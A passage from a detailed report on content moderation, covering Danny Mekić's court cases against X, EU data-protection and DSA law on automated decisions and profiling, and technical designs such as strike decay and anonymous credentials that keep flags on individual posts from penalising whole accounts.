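- He asked what X had shared with NCMEC. He relied on a post in which Elon Musk had said that such reports were automatic, which was not enough against X's explicit denial.
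- He asked about blacklists. Journalists had written about them, but nothing showed that X had put him on one.

The court granted Mekić's request for reputation scores and labels. X denied using any, but he had submitted images showing labels on certain accounts, and the court did not find the denial convincing. The denial is also hard to reconcile with the code X released in 2023, which included a program for calculating users' reputations.

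The court also ordered X to disclose his entries in Guano, an internal system that keeps a chronological record of every action taken on an account. X did not dispute that Guano existed or what it was for. Guano may be the most useful record a platform has on this subject, because it would show when a judgment about a post became a judgment about its author. X had one month to comply and would owe €4,000 for each day after that.

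### The ruling on reasons and the contract

A judge in the same court's small-claims section ruled on the other case the next day. The judgment, available in English as Court of Amsterdam (2024), concerns two articles of the DSA. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove a post, reduce its visibility or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of the terms. The statement must cover the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 12 requires services to offer users a contact point where they can get a quick response that doesn't depend solely on automated tools.

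X argued that Article 17 did not apply because it covers limits on "specific information", and X had restricted an entire account. The judge disagreed, because reducing the visibility of a whole account also reduces the visibility of each post on it. X's reading would have had the perverse result that a platform owed an author an explanation for hiding one post but not for hiding all of them.

In October 2023, X sent Mekić a standard reply telling him to consult the Help Center, and the judge found that it contained none of the required information. X could not prove that its second message had arrived, and that message was too general anyway. The letter of January 2024 came closest but left out how far the restriction had reached and how he could appeal. X also pointed to the huge number of posts on its service, but the judge replied that the law requires more of large platforms.

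Mekić won less on Article 17 than this suggests. The judge found that X had broken it, but refused to issue a formal declaration or order a new statement of reasons, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him. A platform that gives no reasons until somebody sues can apparently remedy much of the violation by explaining itself in court, so it has little incentive to explain itself earlier.

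He did obtain an order for a proper contact point, with a penalty of €100 a day up to €100,000, and damages of $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024), the Amsterdam researcher Paddy Leerssen described the judgment as, to his knowledge, the first on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first to award damages under the DSA. The judge, however, awarded the money for breach of contract. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time for any reason, but the judge found those terms unfair under EU consumer law. A user with a free account would have had no subscription fee to recover.

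### What X blacked out

X blacked out large parts of the Guano notes it handed over, saying those parts would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising system. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), Mekić had received only about 10% of his data. X appealed against the 2024 order.

Three information-law researchers at the University of Amsterdam, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, wrote an unpaid expert opinion in support of access, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (2025). They argued that Guano records the results of moderation, such as the type of signal and the measure taken, and not the logic that produced them. They said an extract about one user would have no commercial value to a competitor, so it could hardly be a trade secret. They added that X had no right to keep much of this information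 secret, because the DSA requires platforms to explain their restrictions and disclose how advertisers target people.

At a hearing in September 2025, two months before the opinion, X argued that abusers could combine logs with their own posts to work out which words its filters look for. Irion and colleagues accepted that some abusers would go to great lengths, but thought they would learn little from a log whose only known violation involved *kinderporno*, a word anyone could have guessed X looks for.

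They also doubted that Guano was mainly a tool against crime. X reported taking 1,506 moderation actions in the Netherlands on legal grounds between October 2024 and March 2025, and more than 4.5 million under its own terms. But about 4.4 million of the actions under its terms concerned platform manipulation and spam. Spammers are the people most likely to request logs in bulk, so the figures also give X's worry some support.

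The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and ruled on 14 April 2026 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2026:961). The *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), from the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, explains how the court weighed each category.

| What X had hidden | May X withhold it? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not safe for work" | No | X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
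| Advertising labels | No | They show a level of reliability and reveal nothing of the underlying logic |
| Spam-filter labels | No | There were few, some were out of date, and X showed no concrete risk |
| Account-security data | No | It differed little from what Mekić already knew |
| Technical data | No | X gave only general arguments |
| Employees' names | Yes | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them |
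| Exact times of automated actions | Yes | Bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X responds, and the day is enough for the user |

The court required X to show a concrete risk for each item and, for the content labels, a concrete risk in relation to Mekić in particular. The operator of a thousand spam accounts might therefore get a different ruling.

Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the court had applied Article 15 to particular facts and had not reinterpreted it (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). She said the judgment did show, however, that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. X had to comply at once, but it was up to Mekić to enforce the order if X did not. The Dutch consumer regulator had already turned down his request to act against X, partly because he was suing.

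Other rulings are less generous to people requesting their data. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2025) describes how another Dutch appeal court, in Arnhem-Leeuwarden, allowed limits on information about who had received someone's data where disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The EU Court of Justice held on 19 March 2026 that even a person's first access request can be "excessive", according to Kellerhals Carrard's *Newsletter* (2026), though under the GDPR the company has to prove that it is. X had hinted at a similar objection to Mekić's request by pointing out that he was a journalist who might write about its systems. The district court answered that he had a right to his own data, and that even another motive would not by itself have made his request an abuse.

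### Credit scores and the meaning of a decision

The rulings that set the limits of Article 22 concern credit scoring. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells it to banks and shops. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

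The EU Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency that produced the score could say it had not decided anything, and the lender, which did decide, would usually not know how the score was produced.

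The second case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a mathematical formula isn't enough, because most people could not understand it. A better explanation might tell them how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach to the Guano notes.

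German courts disagree about how broadly the SCHUFA ruling applies. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart treated a credit score as profiling and not as an automated decision, because the other party to the contract makes the decision. The Stuttgart court expressly disagreed with two rulings by the court in Dresden, which are now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Reed Smith advises companies to make sure they can show that a score is only one of several factors in a decision.

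### How far the rulings reach a moderation score

Mekić did not need to rely on the SCHUFA ruling, because one company had scored his post and restricted his account without involving anyone else. The ruling matters more when a person applies the penalty after seeing a score. For example, a moderator might see "child safety, 0.97" beside an account and suspend it. He made the decision if he read the post and its context first, but a court could treat the score as the decision if he had eight seconds and follows the score every time.

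We could better judge how carefully moderators review posts by whether they open the post, how long they take and whether they catch false flags planted to test them than by how often they disagree with the score. Even careful reviewers would seldom overrule an accurate classifier.

The rulings would probably apply to common moderation scores as follows.

| What the platform does | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
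|---|---|
| Software hides an account after a flag | Yes, if the user depends on the account for work or could face other serious consequences |
| Software closes an account at a set number of strikes | Yes, if losing the account has a significant effect |
| A moderator nearly always follows an outside company's risk score | Probably, by analogy with SCHUFA, and the outside company may owe an explanation too |
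| A reputation score slightly changes how posts rank | Probably not, unless the change is large or lasting |
| A language model describes a user to a moderator, who then reads the posts | Probably not, though the description is still profiling |

The Amsterdam small-claims judge found that X breached its contract with a paying user by restricting the account. This strengthens the analogy with SCHUFA, which concerned contracts, although a shadow ban does not end a contract.

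The significant-effect condition is harder for ordinary users to meet. Mekić's account was invisible in search for only about five days, and the court relied heavily on his profession. A retired teacher with 60 followers might get no protection under Article 22 against the same mistake. Her rights to access, accurate data and a DSA statement of reasons do not depend on her job, so they may be more useful to her.

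The kind of explanation the Court required in Dun & Bradstreet would suit moderation well. X could have told Mekić that its software flagged one word in his post, that his earlier posts played no part, and that the post would have passed without that word. It may be impossible to say exactly which words produced a modern classifier's score, but a company can remove a word and run the text again. It can also rerun the text without the author's record. If the company then told the user, "With no earlier flags, this post would have stayed up," the user could see how one wrong flag makes the next more likely and would know which decision to contest.

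### Guesses about politics and health

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. One exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves.

The EU Court of Justice has extended this protection to inferences. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because publishing it can reveal a person's sexual orientation. A year later, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it added that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it.

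A language model that guesses someone's party from posts about religion or science, as GPT-4o did in the test by Lee and colleagues, produces sensitive data even when it guesses wrong. A user who announces her party membership has made it public, but it is much harder to argue that someone who wrote about church music has made public how he votes.

Moderation labels can come close to this line. Irion and colleagues mention that the Guano notes classify a user's profile by preferences such as "political content". If that means only that the person often posts about politics, it reveals little. Labeling an account, rather than a post, as hostile to a religious group reveals much more about what the account's owner believes, or what software infers they believe.

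In June 2024 the Court of Appeal in Ghent ordered Meta to pay about €27,000 to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament for the far-right party Vlaams Belang, for reducing the reach of his Facebook page. According to Belgian press reports, the court found that Meta had unlawfully profiled his political views. He received some 15,000 times as much as Mekić, perhaps because an elected politician can more easily show how lost reach harmed him.

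### What the regulators advise

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on how the GDPR and the DSA fit together. The Board treats searching for illegal content as processing personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for it even when it searches voluntarily. It also warns that removing content or restricting accounts by software alone can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it favours meaningful human involvement. In the Board's view, the DSA does not exempt companies from the GDPR. X was subject to both laws in Mekić's case and violated both.

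The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, published guidance on content moderation in February 2024. The ICO counts bans, blocked features and reduced visibility as moderation outcomes, and regards a post as personal data when a service can link it to an account. It applies the principle of data minimisation to moderation, and notes that companies can often judge content accurately from the content alone. A platform that routinely feeds an author's record into its classifier would have to explain why it needs that record.

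In July 2025 the same office consulted on separate guidance about profiling tools for online safety, which evaluate users to find, for example, groomers or fake accounts. Separate guidance makes sense because tools that read posts and tools that assess people raise different risks. The distinction is harder to apply when the first tool's output feeds into the second, which happens whenever a platform counts the flags on a user's posts.

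### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a certain period, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. It applies only if the score leads to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour. The ban covers private companies as well as governments, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

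The ban doesn't cover a score for one post, because such a score doesn't evaluate a person over time. It could cover a reputation score built from years of posts, but the platform would usually be using that score in the same context, to decide what to show on its own service. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban allow ordinary commercial scoring of this sort, such as an online shop giving faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods.

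The ban would be much more likely to apply if a social network sold its trust scores to landlords or insurers who used them to turn people away, because users would then be suffering in an unrelated context for what they had posted. The buyer could be liable as well as the seller.

The disproportionality test could also affect platforms that keep their scores to themselves. Someone who permanently loses her account because software misread fifteen posts about a bill could argue that the penalty is out of proportion to what she did. The platform would answer that it was enforcing its rules against what it believed were violations, that a strike count is arithmetic and not AI, and that the DSA requires some suspensions. The second argument is weak if a classifier supplied the numbers. Still, such a user would probably do better with the GDPR, which does not require her to prove that she was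 given a social score.

### Proposals to change the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would become a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The conditions would stay much the same, except that a company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even where a human could have made it.

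The proposal would help platforms. At present a user can argue that automation is not "necessary" for her contract because a moderator could have looked at the post. That argument would fail under the proposal. She would still have the right to ask for human intervention and contest the result, so the dispute would shift from whether software may restrict her account to how quickly a person reviews the restriction afterwards.

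The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. X could have tried to use such a rule against Mekić. His request helped him check whether X had treated him lawfully, but it also served his research on automated decisions. The outcome would depend largely on whether courts accept mixed motives, as the Amsterdam court did.

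The plan was still being debated in March 2026. That month, a temporary committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, decided to seek advice on how the plan would affect fundamental rights, particularly through its changes to Article 9 and to the legal grounds for processing data. Van Bruggen's government also supports revising and simplifying the GDPR. The European Parliament and the EU's member states must both agree before anything changes, and until then the current Article 22 applies.

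Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the country's version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, as long as people are told about them and can contest them before a human. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data. In Britain, a user with a case like Mekić's would therefore gain less from proving that software acted alone than from proving that it had guessed at his politics.

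## Technical designs that keep the two judgments apart

The Amsterdam district court accepted that X could restrict Danny Mekić's account for a few days because of one flagged post, as long as X told him. To protect its users better, a platform has to build its systems so that a flag on a post cannot by itself affect the account. Most designs for this need only ordinary databases and strict rules about which systems may read them. One uses cryptography to let people post without revealing which account they are posting from.

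### Hiding the author from the classifier

The simplest design leaves the author out of the classifier's input. The software sends the classifier a post's words, images and sound, but not the author's name, profile picture, follower count, account age or record. If the classifier needs the thread for context, the software replaces usernames with neutral ones such as "User A". The platform still stores who wrote the post, but looks that up only after the classifier has returned a score.

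Blinding the classifier to the author's record stops it from counting an old mistake as evidence about a new post, and costs almost nothing to run. But the record can still affect moderation at other steps. A platform may use a lower removal threshold for some accounts, or let an author's reputation decide whether a post gets examined at all, as X does in its reply-spam check.

Engineers can catch this with a swap test if they run it on the whole system, not just the classifier. They send each post in a sample through the system twice, once from an account with a clean record and once from an account with two recent flags, and count how often the outcome changes. Germani and Spitale's experiment, described earlier, was a swap test for nationality.

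Language models sometimes give different answers to the same input, so the engineers also need a control in which they send each post twice from the same account. Suppose the outcome changes for 40 of 10,000 posts in the control and for 190 when the author's record changes. The record accounts for roughly 150 of those changes. If nearly all of the 150 are from "leave up" to "remove", the system is judging posts more harshly because of their authors' old flags. The sample should include plenty of posts that score near the threshold, because most posts score close to zero whoever writes them, and a random sample would make the effect look very small.

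A swap test cannot detect bias triggered by the text itself. A model that misclassifies posts because of their dialect will make the same mistake whichever account the engineers attach, so it will pass. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that hate-speech models can also pick up clues to who wrote a post from its wording alone. To address these problems, a platform has to compare error rates across groups of authors and cap how many training posts come from any one person, as Arango and colleagues did.

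Blinding also removes information that would help the author. A model that knows a newspaper's name is less likely to mistake the paper's quotations for its opinions. Blinding can also hide threats, since a remark such as "nice house" can be one if the sender has spent a month describing where the recipient lives. A platform can recover much of this information by giving the model the earlier messages in the conversation without showing which ones a classifier flagged.

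### Keeping post scores away from account systems

Even if a classifier can't see who wrote a post, its scores can still accumulate on the author's account. To prevent that, a platform can keep scores in a store that account systems cannot query. For each post, the store holds a random identifier, the score, the category and the model version, but not the author's name. A separate table links posts to authors, and only one small program, the gate, may read both.

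The gate writes to an account's record only after someone has confirmed a violation. Confirmation could mean that a moderator has read the post and agreed with the flag, or that an image matches a known abuse image and a person has checked the circumstances. The software that issues strikes, ranks accounts or writes risk summaries receives only confirmed violations.

In the earlier example, a classifier flags 9,000 posts that break the rules and 990 that don't. Suppose moderators review every flag and confirm 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. This leaves 8,550 correct violations and 198 wrong ones on people's records, so the wrong share falls from about 10% to about 2%. At a minute per post, the reviews take about 167 hours. If the offence is ten times rarer, the same classifier produces 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. The moderators would then confirm 855 correct flags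 and about 200 wrong ones. Since 19% of the violations on people's records would still be wrong, one quick review is not enough for rare and serious accusations.

X's software flagged Mekić's post on 11 October 2023, and a review cleared it five days later. With the gate in place, X could have hidden the post for those five days and left his account alone.

The gate fails if moderators simply approve whatever the classifier suggests, so the screen should hide the score until they have decided. It also fails if staff copy the scores elsewhere. For example, an analyst studying a spam wave might export the scores and join them to usernames to make a chart, which would recreate the table the design was meant to prevent. The design can't make this impossible, but access rules and logs can make it harder to do and easier to notice.

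A separate store also slows the platform's response to spammers somewhat. An account that posts 5,000 borderline advertisements may never have a confirmed violation, because no moderator reviews them. The platform needs another way to catch it, such as checking its posts for copied text or looking at their timing.

### Counting by policy and letting strikes fade

After recording a violation, the platform has to decide which count to add it to and how long to keep it there. A separate count for each policy keeps unrelated mistakes from adding up. Under a single count, the author who posts 20 times a day has a 27% chance of three wrongful strikes in 90 days. If those strikes are equally likely to fall under any of six policies, her chance of getting three under the same policy is about 2%.

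Separate counts would not help the journalist, whose wrongful strikes would all fall under child safety.

Expiry after a fixed period has an odd effect at the edge. Under a 90-day rule, a user with strikes on day 0 and day 80 reaches three if she gets another on day 89, but not if she gets it on day 91. Decay avoids this by reducing the weight of each strike gradually:

S = Σ w × 2^(−a / h)

S is the user's total under one policy, and the sum runs over her strikes. For each strike, w is its severity weight and a is its age in days. The half-life, h, is the time a strike takes to lose half its weight, so a strike of weight 1 counts as 0.5 after one half-life and 0.25 after two.

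The platform does not have to recalculate the whole sum each time. When a new strike arrives, it can update the old total:

new total = old total × 2^(−days since the last update / h) + w

A half-life of about 62 days keeps the average total the same as under a 90-day expiry rule, because each strike's weight, summed over time, equals 90 days at full weight (half-life / ln 2 = 90). The user above would have a total of 2.28 if the third strike came on day 89 and 2.25 if it came on day 91. Since three strikes on different days always add up to less than 3, the limit has to be below 3. With a limit of 2.5, three evenly spaced strikes reach it only if they fall within about 35 days.

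Decay is harsher than expiry in one way, because a strike never quite reaches zero. After 90 days it still counts for 0.37. A platform that uses decay should therefore also set a final cutoff, for example at 180 days, when the strike is worth about 0.14. Decay is also harder to explain. Most people understand "you have three strikes", but a total of 2.28 that falls over time needs an explanation.

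### Correcting a score for volume and errors

Some systems need a score instead of a count, for example to decide whose posts moderators read first. A fair score can start from the flag rate adjusted with a prior, as described earlier, and then subtract the flags expected from the classifier's known errors.

A classifier's flags come from two sources. If v is the share of an author's posts that break the rules, r is the share of violations the classifier catches and f is its false-positive rate, then

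flag rate = r × v + f × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives the correction:

v = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Take an author with 2,000 posts and five flags, and suppose that r is 90% and f is 0.1%.

1. The platform first pulls the flag rate toward the average by adding 100 imaginary posts with one flag, the prior used earlier. That gives 6 / 2,100, or 0.29%.
2. It subtracts the 0.1% that it would expect from errors alone, leaving 0.19%.
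3. It divides by r − f, or 89.9%, which gives an estimated violation rate of about 0.21%.

The average author in this example breaks the rules in 1% of posts, so this author breaks them about a fifth as often as average, although she would lose some features on Facebook after five strikes in a year. By the same method, an account with 20 flags in 200 posts has an estimated rate of 7.7%, nearly eight times the average.

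The correction is only as good as f. The journalist has 15 flags in 4,000 posts, and an error rate of 0.1% explains only four of them. Few people ever break a child-safety rule, so the other eleven make her look alarming compared with the average for that policy. But suppose 75 of her posts are about the bill and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of harmless posts on that subject. The expected number of wrongful flags would then be 15 on those posts and about four on the rest, which is more than she has, so her flags would no longer be evidence against her.

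Measuring f for each subject takes a lot of work. Reviewers need about 25 wrongful flags to estimate a rate to within roughly a fifth of its value, which takes 125 harmless posts at an error rate of 20% and 25,000 at 0.1%.

A platform could instead estimate the chance of error separately for each flag. *Identification of False Positives Within Social Media Integrity Enforcement* describes a second model that does this for a first model's judgments of users. Engineers would train the second model on a holdout dataset, presumably data not used to train the first model.

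The same probabilities could go into a score, so that three flags with a 90%, 90% and 20% chance of being wrong would count as one violation (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8) instead of three. However, the second model also reads data about the user's actions, which works against blinding because the model could learn to treat flags as mistakes when the user resembles people the platform already trusts.

### Undoing everything that rested on a wrong flag

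To undo a wrong flag completely, a platform has to know which later decisions relied on it. Each time a system or moderator makes a decision, the software can record the decision's ID, the IDs of the flags and earlier decisions it relied on, and the threshold in force at the time.

Suppose, as before, that a platform removes posts that score above 0.9 and lowers the threshold to 0.7 for accounts with a recent flag. A user successfully appeals her first flag. The software then follows the links from that flag to each decision that used it, and checks whether the decision would have been the same without it.

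| Decision | What it rested on | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 1 | A post that scored 0.93 | Void |
| Flag 2 | A post that scored 0.78, above the lowered line | Void, because 0.78 is below the ordinary line |
| Flag 3 | A post that scored 0.95 | Stands |
| Suspension | Three flags | Ends, because only one flag is left |
| Closure of her second account | The suspension | Reversed |
| Lower place in search | Flag 2 | Reversed |

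The published appeal rules of Facebook, TikTok and Bluesky do not cover a case like flag 2, which was not itself a mistake but resulted from one.

Storage is not an obstacle. At 200 bytes of links per decision, the 630 million decisions that eight large platforms reported to the EU in half a year would take up about 126 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

Making every system record what it used is much harder. X's Guano log is a good start, but a chronological list of events does not show that one caused another. A line on the screen saying "three previous violations" may have influenced a moderator, so the record has to include what the screen showed. If engineers have trained a new model on the wrongly flagged post, nobody can trace the post's effect on later scores, and the best remedy is to correct the label before the next training run.

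The platform can't undo some effects. It can't give back the readers an author lost in the meantime. If it has reported her to the police or to a clearing house, it can only send a correction.

Mistaken reversals spread too. If a spammer who runs 300 linked accounts wins one appeal by luck, the software could restore all 300. A platform can limit this by having a person check any reversal that would change more than a few accounts.

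### Proving good standing without revealing the account

The designs described so far rely on the platform to follow its own rules, while anonymous credentials take away its ability to break them. A credential is a piece of data stored on the user's device. The device uses it to prove that the user is allowed to post, without revealing who she is. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

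*BLAC* (2010), by Tsang, Au and colleagues, described the first such system that could block misbehaving users without any third party being able to unmask them.

1. A group manager checks that the user is entitled to join and issues one credential. The credential contains a secret number, x, that even the manager does not know.
2. Each time she posts, her device picks a random serial number s and calculates a tag, t = H(s, site)^x, where H is a function that scrambles its input. The pair (s, t) is her ticket for that post.
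3. The site stores the ticket with the post. Since s is new each time, two tickets from one user look unrelated.
4. If a moderator later decides that the post broke a rule, the site adds the ticket to a public blocklist.
5. Before her next post, her device reads the list and proves that fewer than d of its tickets came from her secret.

The site learns only that the user is below the limit. If she has reached it, her device ends the connection, and the site learns only that some blocked user tried to post. She can't use someone else's ticket to escape a penalty or frame them, because her device must prove that each ticket came from the secret in its own credential.

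The site can also take tickets off the list. Tsang and colleagues suggest blocking someone for a week for bad language and a month for posting copyrighted material.

A platform that uses such a system cannot label an account, because it doesn't know which posts come from the same author. For the same reason, it cannot give its classifier an author's record or ask a language model to summarise her history, and its moderators judge each post without knowing about her earlier ones.

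### Making the proofs faster

BLAC's main weakness is that the work grows with the blocklist. The prototype allowed only one strike and ran on a dual-core desktop computer of the time. With 400 tickets on the list, the server took 0.46 seconds to check one user, and the user's device took 0.73 seconds to produce the proof. Each extra ticket added about a thousandth of a second on the server and 0.27 kilobytes of data. At that rate, a list of a million tickets would require about 17 minutes of server computing and 270 megabytes of traffic for every post.

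Later systems reduced this burden. PEREA, by some of the same researchers, checks only the user's most recent tickets, so the list can be any length, but a user who posts enough before a moderator reacts escapes the penalty. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) makes the server's work grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds only a small fixed amount of work. It also lets a site combine its own blocklist with those of other sites.

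Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ShadowBlock* that SNARKBlock handles appeals badly, because removing one entry from its list forces all the remaining users to make their proofs again. They also criticise ALPACA, a newer system with constant-size proofs, because its list can only grow. A site can mark a ban as lifted, but it can't delete the entry. Their own system, ShadowBlock, uses a data structure that allows real removal and lets users keep most of an old proof. Deng and colleagues are describing their competitors, but any moderation system needs real removal, since platforms reverse many decisions on appeal.

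### Keeping the record on the user's device

The most complete design is *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which moves the user's record from the platform's server to her own device and uses proofs to stop her from altering it. Its example is a version of Wikipedia with anonymous editors.

1. The device keeps the record, which has separate scores for hate, spam and quality. The server holds only a commitment, a code that fixes the contents without revealing them.
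2. To make an edit, the device proves that the user's weighted total is high enough, that she is within her limit of edits and that she has recently checked for penalties. It hands over two random tickets, one that can change her scores and one that can ban her.
3. If a moderator objects to the edit, the server puts the matching ticket on a public bulletin board with an encrypted instruction, such as "subtract 3".
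4. The device looks up its open tickets, applies any instructions and proves that it skipped none.
5. Each update reveals the serial number of the old record, so the user cannot go back to a version from before the penalty.

The site chooses how much weight to give each score. Suppose a user's scores are −1 for hate, −4 for spam and 10 for quality, and the weights are 5, 1 and 1. Her total is −5 − 4 + 10, or 1, so she may edit if the threshold is 0. The site learns that she passed, but not her total or her individual scores.

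An editor's device takes about a third of a second in most configurations to prove that she may edit, and 0.7 to 1.1 seconds for a proof that also checks one ticket. The server verifies a proof in 2.8 milliseconds. These times come from an eight-core desktop computer, and a phone would probably be slower. Shih and colleagues estimate that an average active editor on the English Wikipedia makes 239 edits a month, or about eight a day. At no more than 0.585 seconds per open ticket, checking her tickets would take her device under five seconds a day.

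One server handled 268 requests a second, far more than the roughly 18 edits a second that all the Wikipedias together receive. TikTok gets roughly 35 billion uploads a quarter, or about 4,400 a second, which would need around 17 such servers on average. This estimate leaves out traffic peaks and the work of maintaining the bulletin board, but computing power alone probably isn't stopping large platforms from trying this.

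Tickets expire, for example after 24 hours, and the device ignores any penalty that arrives later. This protects people from a platform that searches their old posts for violations. A 24-hour limit suits Wikipedia, where editors make 90% of reversals within five hours, but would not suit Pinterest, whose median decision in late 2025 came more than a year after the post.

A wrong penalty still counts against the user. In the example program, each ticket can be used only once and a ban sets all the user's scores to minus infinity, so undoing a penalty or a ban would seem to need another kind of ticket. Designers could add one, since the system lets them program their own rules.

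### Where anonymity breaks down

Anonymous credentials work only if each person can get just one, because a banned user could otherwise get another. Tsang and colleagues assume that the group manager prevents this. One solution is to tie each credential to an identity document. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* (Rosenberg, 2024) describes zk-creds, which lets someone prove a fact from a passport in under 150 milliseconds without revealing the passport. People without a suitable document would need another way to enrol.

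The anonymity also has gaps. A user has to hide her internet address, for example with the Tor network, or the site can link her posts without any credential. Her writing may also identify her, since a model can sometimes recognise an author from the text. Her device must store its open tickets, which identify her recent posts to anyone who seizes or subpoenas it. Shih and colleagues warn that this may make such systems unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses. Shared blocklists can also leak information. For example, if Wikipedia imported only YouTube's blocked tickets, turning someone away would reveal that they had used YouTube.

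The journalist would gain little from any of this. She writes under her own name, and her readers follow her because they know who she is. A platform that displays her posts on one profile can link them. Anonymous credentials suit wiki edits, comment sections and forums, where contributors don't need an audience.

They also prevent the platform from finding harms that appear only across many posts, such as a man sending the same friendly questions to forty girls. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) is a draft standard for identifying bots from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It describes abuse controls that depend on knowing who the abuser is as "incompatible with anonymous authentication", and its design does not support lists of blocked users.

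BLAC and zk-promises show that a system can block people whose individual posts a moderator has judged, but not people whose posts each look harmless. Limits on posting help a little. The zk-promises example allows users with low scores one edit a day and users with high scores ten, so a newcomer would need about forty days to write to forty strangers.

### Standards work and what is in use

Privacy Pass is a family of IETF standards for anonymous tokens that let a website check that a visitor has passed some test without identifying the visitor. Yun (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, reports that the basic versions are widely deployed. Each basic token works once and carries no record of the visitor's conduct.

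Yun's draft proposed a more flexible credential called ARC, which a device could turn into a fixed number of unlinkable tokens for each site. The working group dropped it on 22 July 2026. According to the IETF's page on the draft (2026), the group could not develop an attractive version with post-quantum unlinkability. Without that property, a site could save today's tokens and later use a quantum computer to work out which came from the same person.

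Anonymous Credit Tokens, a proposal from researchers at Google and Cloudflare, work more like a prepaid card. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez (2026) describe a balance that the user spends in parts, receiving anonymous change each time. The site sees the amount spent but not the balance. They say that the unlinkability holds however much computing power an attacker has, which would answer the objection that ended ARC, although a quantum computer could probably still forge credits.

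The IETF lists the February version (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) as an individual draft, so it is far from being a standard. The public can try the tokens in Cloudflare's *ACT Demo*.

Credits limit only how much people post. The site decides on any refund when the user spends the credit, usually before anybody has judged the post, so it cannot penalize her for a violation that a moderator finds the next day. The main advance in zk-promises is that it handles late penalties, but its published code, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), carries a warning that it is full of security vulnerabilities and meant only for measuring performance. Rosenberg notes that few anonymous credential schemes have reached large-scale use despite decades of research.

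| Design | In use? | Harms it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier | Partly. TikTok describes software that checks a post's words, images and sound, but X's spam check considers the author's standing | Threats and sarcasm that make sense only with earlier messages |
| Separate score store | Partly. X puts its reply-spam labels on replies, not accounts | Floods of borderline posts that nobody has time to confirm |
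| Count per policy | Yes, with expiry, at TikTok. None of the five strike systems compared earlier publishes a decay formula | Violations spread thinly over many rules |
| Corrected score | None of those five adjusts for the number of posts in its published rules | Spammers who add harmless posts to lower their rate |
| Linked decision records | Partly. Several platforms cancel the strike itself after an appeal | Abusers whom a mistaken reversal restores |
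| Anonymous credentials | One-time tokens, yes. Versions with bans or reputation exist as research prototypes | Grooming, stalking and networks of fake accounts |

A platform can catch most of what the first five designs miss by having a separate team or system look for patterns of behaviour. It could check whom an account writes to and what it copies, but not post scores or old flags. It would detect the man who wrote to forty girls, but not the journalist, whose account is unusual only because it has been flagged repeatedly.

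## Rules for notice, appeal and retention

Even a platform that keeps post scores out of its account systems will sometimes penalise the wrong person. She can get the mistake corrected only if she finds out about it and the post still exists when someone reviews the decision.

### Naming the post and the effect

A useful notice to the journalist would quote her sentence about the child-abuse bill and name the rule it supposedly broke. It would also state what the platform had done to her account, for example "your posts will not appear in search until 14 May".

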